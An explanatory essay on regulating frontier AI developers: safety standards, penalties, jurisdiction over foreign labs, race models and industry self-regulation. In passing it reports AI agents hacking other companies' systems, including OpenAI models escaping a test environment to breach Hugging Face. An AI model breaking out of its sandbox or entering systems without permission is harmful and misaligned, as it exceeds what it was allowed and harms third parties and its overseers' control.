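# Penalising lax AI developers, and reaching those outside a regulator's jurisdiction

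## Safety standards, penalties and jurisdiction: the basic concepts

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and since 2024 several governments have passed laws that require those companies to manage the dangers their models pose, with penalties for those that don't. Critics of regulation have long objected that such rules burden the companies that obey them, while careless companies, or companies in other countries, carry on as before. How far that objection holds for AI depends on what the rules require, who can punish a breach, and whether they can enforce the punishment against a company in another country.

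### Frontier developers and their duties

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Because the state of the art changes, legislators usually define the term by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, and applies its fuller duties only to "large" frontier developers, which it defines by revenue.

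The European Union's AI Act starts with a wider class, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, carries "systemic risk" and adds further duties, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also meet two other conditions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model between the two figures therefore counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU but falls outside Korea's class.

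A safety standard is a written statement of what a developer must do to limit risk. Most standards for frontier developers cover similar ground:

- **A risk framework.** The developer publishes a document that sets out which disasters its models might contribute to, how it will look for warning signs, and what it will do if it finds them.
- **Testing.** It checks each model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and for behaviour that resists human control.
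- **Security.** It protects the model's trained parameters from theft, and keeps the model out of computer systems it has no business entering.
- **Incident reports.** It tells a public authority when something serious goes wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days for this in most cases.

The security item has become less theoretical. The Straits Times, in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), linked growing pressure on the White House with reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

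A lax developer is one that skips measures a standard requires, whether or not that standard legally binds it. If the developer breaks a law, the usual sanction is a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state without a criminal conviction. A regulator or court may also be able to issue a stop order, which halts, restricts or withdraws a model.

### Four sources of standards, and who can punish a breach

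The simplest source of safety standards is a company's own policy. OpenAI, for instance, committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger that people lose control of a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that the company had released new models without doing so. If nothing outside the company backs the policy, only the company can punish a lapse, by disciplining a manager or delaying a release, and it has little reason to punish itself severely.

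Outsiders need some other law to work with. They may be able to use the law against misleading the public, since a safety policy is also a public statement. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office said in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) that the accusations include deceptive safety claims. The case is only weeks old, so it is too early to know how much weight a court will give to a broken safety promise.

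Companies can also make voluntary commitments, either jointly or to a government. The current American example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (named as SpaceX in later accounts) agreed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough power to prevent unintended hacking, to bring in independent auditors, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

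The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A signatory that misses a deadline faces no fine, but it risks embarrassment and the displeasure of the White House, and perhaps a lawsuit of the Californian kind if it tells the public that it complied.

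A code of practice backed by law is closer to regulation. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, details how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is optional, but the Act itself requires these developers to test their models adversarially, by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

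Schwab and colleagues describe the limits of that benefit. Following the code does not fulfil a company's duty under the Act. Companies are formally presumed to comply only if they follow a harmonised standard, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the European Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so the most detailed safety rules in Europe bind only the companies that sign them.

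The AI Office, part of the Commission, can punish breaches of the Act. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Fines for general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that declined to sign the code faces the same Office and the same fines, and has to show in some other way that it meets the Act.

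The last source is a statute that binds developers directly. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a risk framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Private parties have to rely on other laws. Duball reports that a class action accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud statute over an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

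SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes into its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk practices, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the means to check those disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Once a statute requires a developer to implement the framework it publishes, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer departs from it. The Midas Project could therefore argue that OpenAI's missing risk assessments may have broken the law as well as a promise.

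### Two kinds of jurisdiction

All of these penalties require the authority to have power over the company. Lawyers divide that power into jurisdiction to prescribe, which is a state's legal power to make rules that cover a person or an act, and jurisdiction to enforce, which is its power to compel obedience. Jurisdiction to enforce generally stops at the state's borders.

Suppose a country bans toys painted with lead, and a mail-order shop abroad keeps posting them to customers there. The country may well have jurisdiction to prescribe, since the toys reach children there, and its regulator fines the shop €50,000. But the shop has no office, stock or bank account in the country. The regulator cannot send bailiffs across the border to collect the money, so the owner ignores the fine, even though it is valid.

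The regulator can still stop the parcels at customs or seize money that local customers owe the shop. It can also ask the shop's own government for help, but that government may refuse. How much the regulator can achieve depends on what the shop has, or wants, inside the country.

The same is true of a frontier developer. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California can make rules for it and can reach its people and property if it disobeys. A company that sells access to its model from abroad may fall under the rules of the places where its customers live while keeping everything it owns somewhere else. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that put models on the EU market. The hardest case is a developer that gives away an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download and run it, so the developer may have no local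 customers to lose or income to seize.

### Where the developers are, and what other countries require

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but both fall below California's training compute threshold, according to outside estimates. Every other government has to deal with models built elsewhere by companies it "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

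Their August 2026 working paper is the most detailed account of what those governments have done about it. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence. They looked for four types of provision, namely duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to evaluate models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and related monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. AI tools helped to extract and code much of the material, a researcher checked every entry, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When a complete search found no provision, the team recorded that as a result.

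The 101 legal and policy documents collected by the cut-off of 30 July 2026 contained 382 relevant provisions. Only 85, or 22 percent, were binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and bills that no legislature had passed. The EU accounted for 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil for 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. The binding provisions often do not cover the companies at issue here. For example, the United Kingdom has twelve, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

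The gap is clearest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, of which six were binding. They conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, alongside the EU's Article 55, as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The safer reading is that the EU has such a duty, South Korea arguably has one, and the other eighteen jurisdictions do not.

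Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best known, has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

The 22 percent figure is a share of provisions, and a single strong duty can matter more than a dozen weak ones. The study also recorded what documents require, which is not always how people treat them. One Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding provision in the dataset. Such pressure can work on companies that want the government's business or need its goodwill, but a developer with no presence in Japan may want neither. The study also left out defence, voluntary industry commitments, and the law of the United States and China, so it cannot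 show how well the developers' home governments control them.

In most countries, then, a lax frontier developer is a foreign company that has broken no binding local rule. A government that wants to change this must first decide whether to punish lax developers at all, given the objection that penalties weigh most on the companies already trying to comply. If it decides to, it must then work out whether it can reach a developer whose offices, staff and money are all in another country.

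## Does regulation penalise responsible companies?

Critics who say that safety rules hurt the wrong companies make four claims: only companies that obey a rule pay for it, companies that honestly report their failures supply the evidence against themselves, foreign rivals escape the rule, and the fixed costs of compliance favour large incumbents. All four claims contain some truth, but they need different remedies.

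### Compliance costs

A developer that follows a safety standard pays for tests, security staff and reports, and may have to launch later, while a lax developer avoids all of this. After Anthropic explained how it watermarks its models' text to comply with the EU AI Act, Masnick (2026) argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted a Deepfake Detector* that the burden would fall hardest on people who use the technology properly. That argument was about users, but it extends easily to developers.

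Several sets of rules can multiply compliance costs. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal statute that overrides state laws.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, connects the complaint to penalties. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) criticised a New York bill that at the time allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. He argued that if $10 million is a small fraction of a lab's revenue, the lab will probably treat violations as a cost of doing business. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

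The best reply is that careful companies carry this cost with or without a law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) predicts that competition will wear down voluntary commitments because rivals can spend less on safety. A law makes a careful company's position worse only to the extent that it adds paperwork and leaves lax rivals alone. Taken by itself, Frazier's remark about small fines is a reason for larger ones.

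In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) responded to Frazier's concern about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that other states could copy a well-drafted law more easily than they could write an incompatible one. The New York and Illinois laws do resemble California's, which supports Salib so far. Frazier also worried that courts in different states would read similar words differently. It is too early to tell, because the laws are too new to have produced much case law.

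### Disclosure as evidence

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a test of the claim about honesty. In July, during one of the company's own cybersecurity tests, its models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

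The state's attorney general nonetheless subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) links the suit to the Hugging Face hack. A lawyer at another lab could respond by advising it to stay silent about its own incidents.

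The sequence of events does not prove that candour led to the lawsuit. A company whose systems are broken into may have its own records and its own reasons to complain, so OpenAI could not count on the incident staying secret.

The company seems to have disclosed more than California required. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake. Amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. A company that reports more than the law requires takes a legal risk that rivals can avoid by reporting less.

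If the penalty for an incident is the same whether or not the company reports it, and hidden incidents are only sometimes discovered, a company does better to hide them. Legislators can reverse this incentive by treating concealment as a more serious breach than the incident itself.

SB 53 partly avoids penalising responsible companies. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must report critical incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, so failing to report one is itself a violation. The law's ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which gives some protection to an honest developer that turns out to be wrong.

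### Rivals abroad

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without it, America would lose the AI race to China. The moratorium did not become law, but the argument is still common. In Frazier's version, onerous and poorly written rules make bad actors more likely to move to other jurisdictions or rely on models from outside the United States.

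In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Cornell Tech researcher Benjamin Laufer describes an apparent example from the summer of 2026. In June the American government told Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks China's Moonshot AI launched a model called Kimi K3, whose trained parameters it later made public.

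The timing suggests a link, but it does not show that the restriction caused the release or that many customers switched. The order was also a national security measure that took a product off the market, which is much more disruptive than a general duty to test models or report incidents. The episode does show that a government can act quickly against a company at home while a foreign developer makes a powerful model available to anyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, American regulators should expect such foreign rivals to remain.

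However, the rules can still apply to a foreign developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer that wants European customers has the same duties as a European company. The claim is fully true only of a developer that has no presence or assets in the country and doesn't want to do business there.

### Fixed costs and large incumbents

A safety programme that costs $200 million regardless of company size would take 2% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 40% from one that earns $500 million. Frazier makes the same argument about penalties. A $10 million fine that a large lab could easily pay could put a small one out of business. An attorney general with few staff might also pursue the smallest labs first, since they have fewer lawyers and weaker compliance departments. The dominant labs would then benefit from a law aimed at them.

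Salib answers that some of these objections would apply to any law, because any fine or compliance burden weighs more on a startup than on an incumbent. A particular law should be judged by how well it limits this problem. The New York bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, as did SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Few startups have that much to spend, and Salib thinks those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. SB 53 similarly places a lighter transparency duty on developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

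Thresholds deal with most of the objection, but Frazier points out that a company just below a threshold has to spend money preparing to cross it. Legislators could phase the duties in so that fewer apply at once.

Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported in September 2025 that AI companies opposed SB 53 and that OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is the state's environmental review law, which critics blame for slow housebuilding. If safety rules simply benefited incumbents, these companies would probably have welcomed the bill. OpenAI later changed its mind, after its own models had hacked another company, so its change of position is little evidence of whether the law protects it from competition.

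More competitors also might not make AI safer. Dziuda, who co-wrote a working paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, told UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have room to pursue safety as well as new capabilities. This result is theoretical, and fewer competitors might mean higher prices, but a rule can favour large companies and still make AI safer.

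### Three labs compared

In a hypothetical example, labs A and B each earn $10 billion a year. A spends $200 million on a safety programme. B saves that money by skipping the programme and gains another $300 million by launching earlier, so laxity is worth $500 million to B. Lab C does the same as B from another country, and has no offices or assets where A and B are.

| Situation | How far A trails B | How far A trails C |
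|---|---|---|
| No rule | $500 million | $500 million |
| A rule that nobody enforces | $500 million, plus A's reporting costs | $500 million, plus A's reporting costs |
| A rule enforced on B, with no Lab C in the market | Nothing | – |
| A rule enforced on B, which C escapes | Nothing | $500 million, plus A's reporting costs |

With no rule, A's caution already puts it at a disadvantage, but it can drop the programme if it falls too far behind. An unenforced rule takes that option away from A, which respects the law, and leaves B free to carry on. Critics have this situation in mind, and they are right that A would be better off with no rule.

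Enforcement removes B's advantage if the expected penalty exceeds $500 million, because B then runs the programme too and both labs pay the same costs. The fine itself must be larger than that if B has a fair chance of escaping notice. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would do little to deter B.

When C escapes the rule, A trails C by about as much as it did with no rule, but B, which used to be level with C, is now $500 million behind. So a lax domestic company has more reason than a careful one to complain about foreign rivals. A company that presents itself as responsible and makes this complaint is in effect admitting that it would skip the programme if the law allowed.

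A can lose in one way. B now launches later, and C may pick up the customers that B's early launch used to win. If C gained B's whole $300 million on top of its own, its lead over A would grow to $800 million. A would then face one lax rival instead of two, but that rival would be stronger. This shift to C is leakage, and its size depends on how easily customers can switch to C and whether the regulator can reach C through things C needs from abroad, such as sales, chips or payments.

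The table also assumes that A stays careful whatever its rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It analyses the choices of 338 people paired online as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The leader at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything. This risk rose with each Unsafe choice, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

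The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but found no significant difference. The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of how people played. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

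The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against inferring cause and effect from them. Online volunteers playing for small sums also differ greatly from the board of an AI company. Still, the pattern fits the worry that B's laxity spreads to A. If it does, enforcement against B may protect A's safety programme as well as A's profits.

The claim about compliance costs is therefore an argument for penalties and against passing rules that nobody intends to enforce. The claim about disclosure is an argument for penalties that make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Fixed costs are a reason to exempt small developers or give them lighter duties, but a weak reason to oppose rules for a company that earns $10 billion.

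Only the claim about foreign rivals can become an argument against regulating, and only if the regulator cannot reach the rival, customers can easily switch to it, and its models are at least as dangerous as the ones they replace. If any of these conditions fails, the domestic rule still does some good.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

So far it has gone without saying that a rule raises safety if companies obey it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can fail. Their mathematical model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The order of moves is as follows:

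1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in the AI's performance and in its safety.
3. The specialist adds to either or both.
4. The product earns revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and the two companies split it in a fixed proportion.

Either company can stay out, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, they split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

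Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to bring the product up to 0.45. The product is already above that level, but the rule lets the developer cut its own safety investment to zero, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses 0.025 in revenue, so it gains overall. The specialist has to supply all 0.45 units, which more than triples its safety costs, but it still makes a profit and does not withdraw. The product ends up at 0.45, less safe than with no rule.

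Without the rule, this trick would not have worked. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 units, and the developer would have lost more revenue than it saved. The developer can contribute nothing because the rule guarantees the specialist's effort. In this version, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, provided it isn't so high that a company drops out, but the developer still contributes nothing.

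A duty on the developer reverses the result. If the regulator requires 0.3 units of safety from the developer and 0.6 in the finished product, each company adds 0.3 and safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Each company's profit also rises, from 0.375 to about 0.398. Without regulation, both companies do too little safety work because each bears the whole cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and, without a rule to enforce its promise, would gain by breaking it.

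Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every version of the model with quadratic costs, some weak rule of this kind backfires, as long as both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. They also ran 49,686 simulations in which the two companies could bargain over the split of revenue, and the effect still appeared. Rules that bind only the developer never backfired, but rules that bind both companies can if they are weak enough.

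Most of the model's analysis assumes a single specialist, and the researchers leave competition between several developers or specialists for later work. The model also assumes that the specialist cannot make the product less safe, although in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Laufer says that the model is not a measure of any existing law. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, and the EU AI Act covers both developers and the companies that build applications, so neither has the structure that causes the problem. The result is a warning against regulating the uses of AI while leaving developers alone, which would put the burden on the hospital's software supplier rather than on the much larger company that built the underlying AI model.

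### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

Both companies in that model obey the rules, so it has no lax developer. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied races in which some teams cut corners. They use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments with rewards.

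Two teams race for a large prize. In each round, a careful team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. With probability p, a careless winner suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

Two careless teams finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but lose their winnings with probability p. They do better on average than the careful pair if s(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5, the risk must be below about 33%.

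Teams are still tempted to be careless at higher risks, because a careless team wins the whole prize against a careful one. In the model, carelessness spreads until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, but imitation makes most of them careless. There is a case for intervention only in this middle range. Above it, teams become careful on their own.

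The researchers then let careful teams slow down a careless rival by giving up some of their own speed. In practice, a company might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. Careful teams could instead reward each other with knowledge or staff, which would speed them up.

In the middle range, punishment reduced carelessness, most of all when it slowed the punisher little and the target a lot. Strong punishment helped even if the punisher lost as much speed as the target. Rewards generally achieved less, and did better only when they set the giver back a lot but had a much larger effect on the team that received them.

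Below 33%, the comparison reversed. When punishment was severe but put little burden on the punisher, it suppressed fast development that would have left the teams better off, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards did not cause this harm. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment works better when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

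The kind of punishment also mattered. In one variant, careless teams could be caught in any round and lose that round's income. This did not change the results. One round's income is trivial next to the final prize, whereas a delay can make a team lose the prize. This suggests that fines may do little in a close race unless they are very large, and that an order to stop may do more.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues later looked for a way to punish without over-regulating. In their model, described in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), teams can agree in advance to take precautions. Only teams that agree and then cheat are punished, so a team that refuses to commit faces no punishment, however careless it is.

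At low risk, the openly careless teams took over and nobody punished them, so the over-regulation disappeared. At medium risk, there was usually less carelessness than with punishment alone. Teams gained little by refusing to commit at this level of risk, because the teams willing to commit dropped their own precautions when they met a team that refused. The results were similar whether rivals or an outside institution did the punishing.

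Like this scheme, SB 53 holds a large developer to a framework the developer wrote itself, but the developer cannot opt out of writing one. That difference matters for public safety. In these models a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, so "better off" means better off for the racers. If a careless developer can also help someone start an epidemic, a risk well below 33% may be far too high for everyone else, and much of what is over-regulation in the models would be sensible caution. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge the same limitation in their experiment.

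The exact boundaries also depend on an assumed speed advantage that nobody has measured for AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers this literature, notes that existing models mostly assume the winner takes all. The review suggests that several advanced AI systems may coexist instead, as A's and B's do in the example above. A developer has less reason to take risks if it can come second and still earn billions.

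Most of these results also assume that punishment is effective. *Both eyes open* (2023) treats the regulators as players with their own incentives. A government can pay private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay them all in advance and take the money back if it discovers wrongdoing they missed. Regulators that depend on bounties lose their income if they succeed in making companies behave.

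*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models bad publicity in place of a regulator. In its simulations, the threat to a developer's reputation could make safe products spread, but not if press coverage was unreliable or safety cost too much. The 2021 commitment model has a similar weakness. When punishment hurt the careful teams nearly as much as it hurt the cheats, some teams did well by signing the agreement and then ignoring it.

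## What an industry body can do to a member that ignores its standard

In Han and colleagues' models, companies that sign an agreement can directly punish any that break it. A real trade association has no police or power to tax, so it has to take away something the member wants or persuade someone else to do so.

### Sanctions without a statute

The easiest sanction for an association to impose is to publicly name the members that fall short of its standard. This harms them only if customers, investors, staff or officials act on the news, and they are more likely to act on a specific finding by a credible inspector than on a general complaint.

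An association can also expel a member, which then loses its seat at meetings, its access to shared research and the right to use the association's name. A company that joined mainly for the name can operate without it, but expulsion is serious when outsiders refuse to deal with non-members.

Certification works similarly. An outside firm inspects the company and issues a certificate that it can later withdraw. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy software without the certificate, but someone using a free chatbot will probably never look for it.

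Insurers can raise a careless company's premium or refuse to cover it. This matters most where a law or a lender requires insurance. A developer rich enough to bear its own losses can go without insurance, unless an investor or large customer requires it.

Suppliers and customers can refuse to do business with a member that ignores the standard. Only a few companies supply advanced chips and large data centres, so a joint refusal might stop a training run. But the suppliers would lose a large customer, and some of them build competing models.

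Members can even agree to pay fines, perhaps out of a deposit. But a member can resign, so it will pay a fine only while membership is worth more to it than the fine. The value of membership also limits how much expulsion or the loss of a certificate can hurt a member.

Lab B, from the earlier comparison, gains $500 million a year by skipping its safety programme. Suppose B would lose 40 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales. Expulsion would then outweigh this gain only if it drove away more than $1.25 billion of sales a year, or 12.5% of B's $10 billion revenue. If B would lose fewer sales than that, it does better to leave the association.

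### Responsible Care: a standard with no sanctions

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The programme had no outside inspectors at first and no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes.

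Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic releases each facility had reported to the federal government by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. A firm therefore scored badly if its plants were dirtier than similar plants, regardless of its size.

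Firms that polluted more were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

Members differed from non-members in other ways, which makes it difficult to isolate the programme's effect. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two later papers, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds.

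One explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI standard should work best against failures that are expensive for the developer itself, such as the theft of its model, and less well against unlikely disasters whose victims would mostly be strangers.

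The association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. Both datasets end before then, so the poor pollution results come from the earlier version of the programme, in which companies vouched for their own compliance.

### Nuclear operators: peer review with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect and rate each plant, usually about every two years. INPO keeps its detailed reports from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

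Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, each operator knew that a serious accident at any plant might close them all, so the careful companies had a strong reason to pressure the careless ones.

They also had outside help. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant.

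The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the commission mattered, because the owner acted on INPO's criticism only after the commission had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant in peer reviews for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of management, and the company's top executives soon left.

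AI developers are also hostages of each other to some extent, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh rules for all. But they have less reason to cooperate than the nuclear operators had. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so a company could share what it knew about safety without losing customers to its neighbour. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and each could gain from the other's delay.

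### Brokers: a private body that can end a business

Private bodies have more power in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to stop trading for the public.

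In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation for failures that included outages and misleading information. A firm that thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court.

Even these fines depend on membership. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine. A broker who wants to keep working in the industry will pay, but one who has left can often ignore the fine.

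An Effective Altruism Forum post by a user called Mark proposes a similar body for frontier AI. It could require safety work before a release, such as having outside experts try to make the model misbehave. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Industry funding would let the body pay market wages, which government salary rules often prevent, and the labs could lend it safety staff to help write audit rules.

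Mark acknowledges the worry that the industry would capture such a body, but argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying and that a formal process would at least be public. The proposal leaves many details open, most importantly whether membership would be compulsory. Without compulsory membership, the body would have committees like FINRA's but would lack FINRA's power to expel a firm from the market.

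### How far AI companies have kept their promises

The AI industry's first large set of promises had no such power behind it. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more followed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

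In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and marked each of the sixteen companies on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

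Wang and colleagues could score only public evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company had no protection. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But an outsider who wants to punish a broken promise has the same problem, because they cannot tell whether a company has poor security or has not disclosed its measures.

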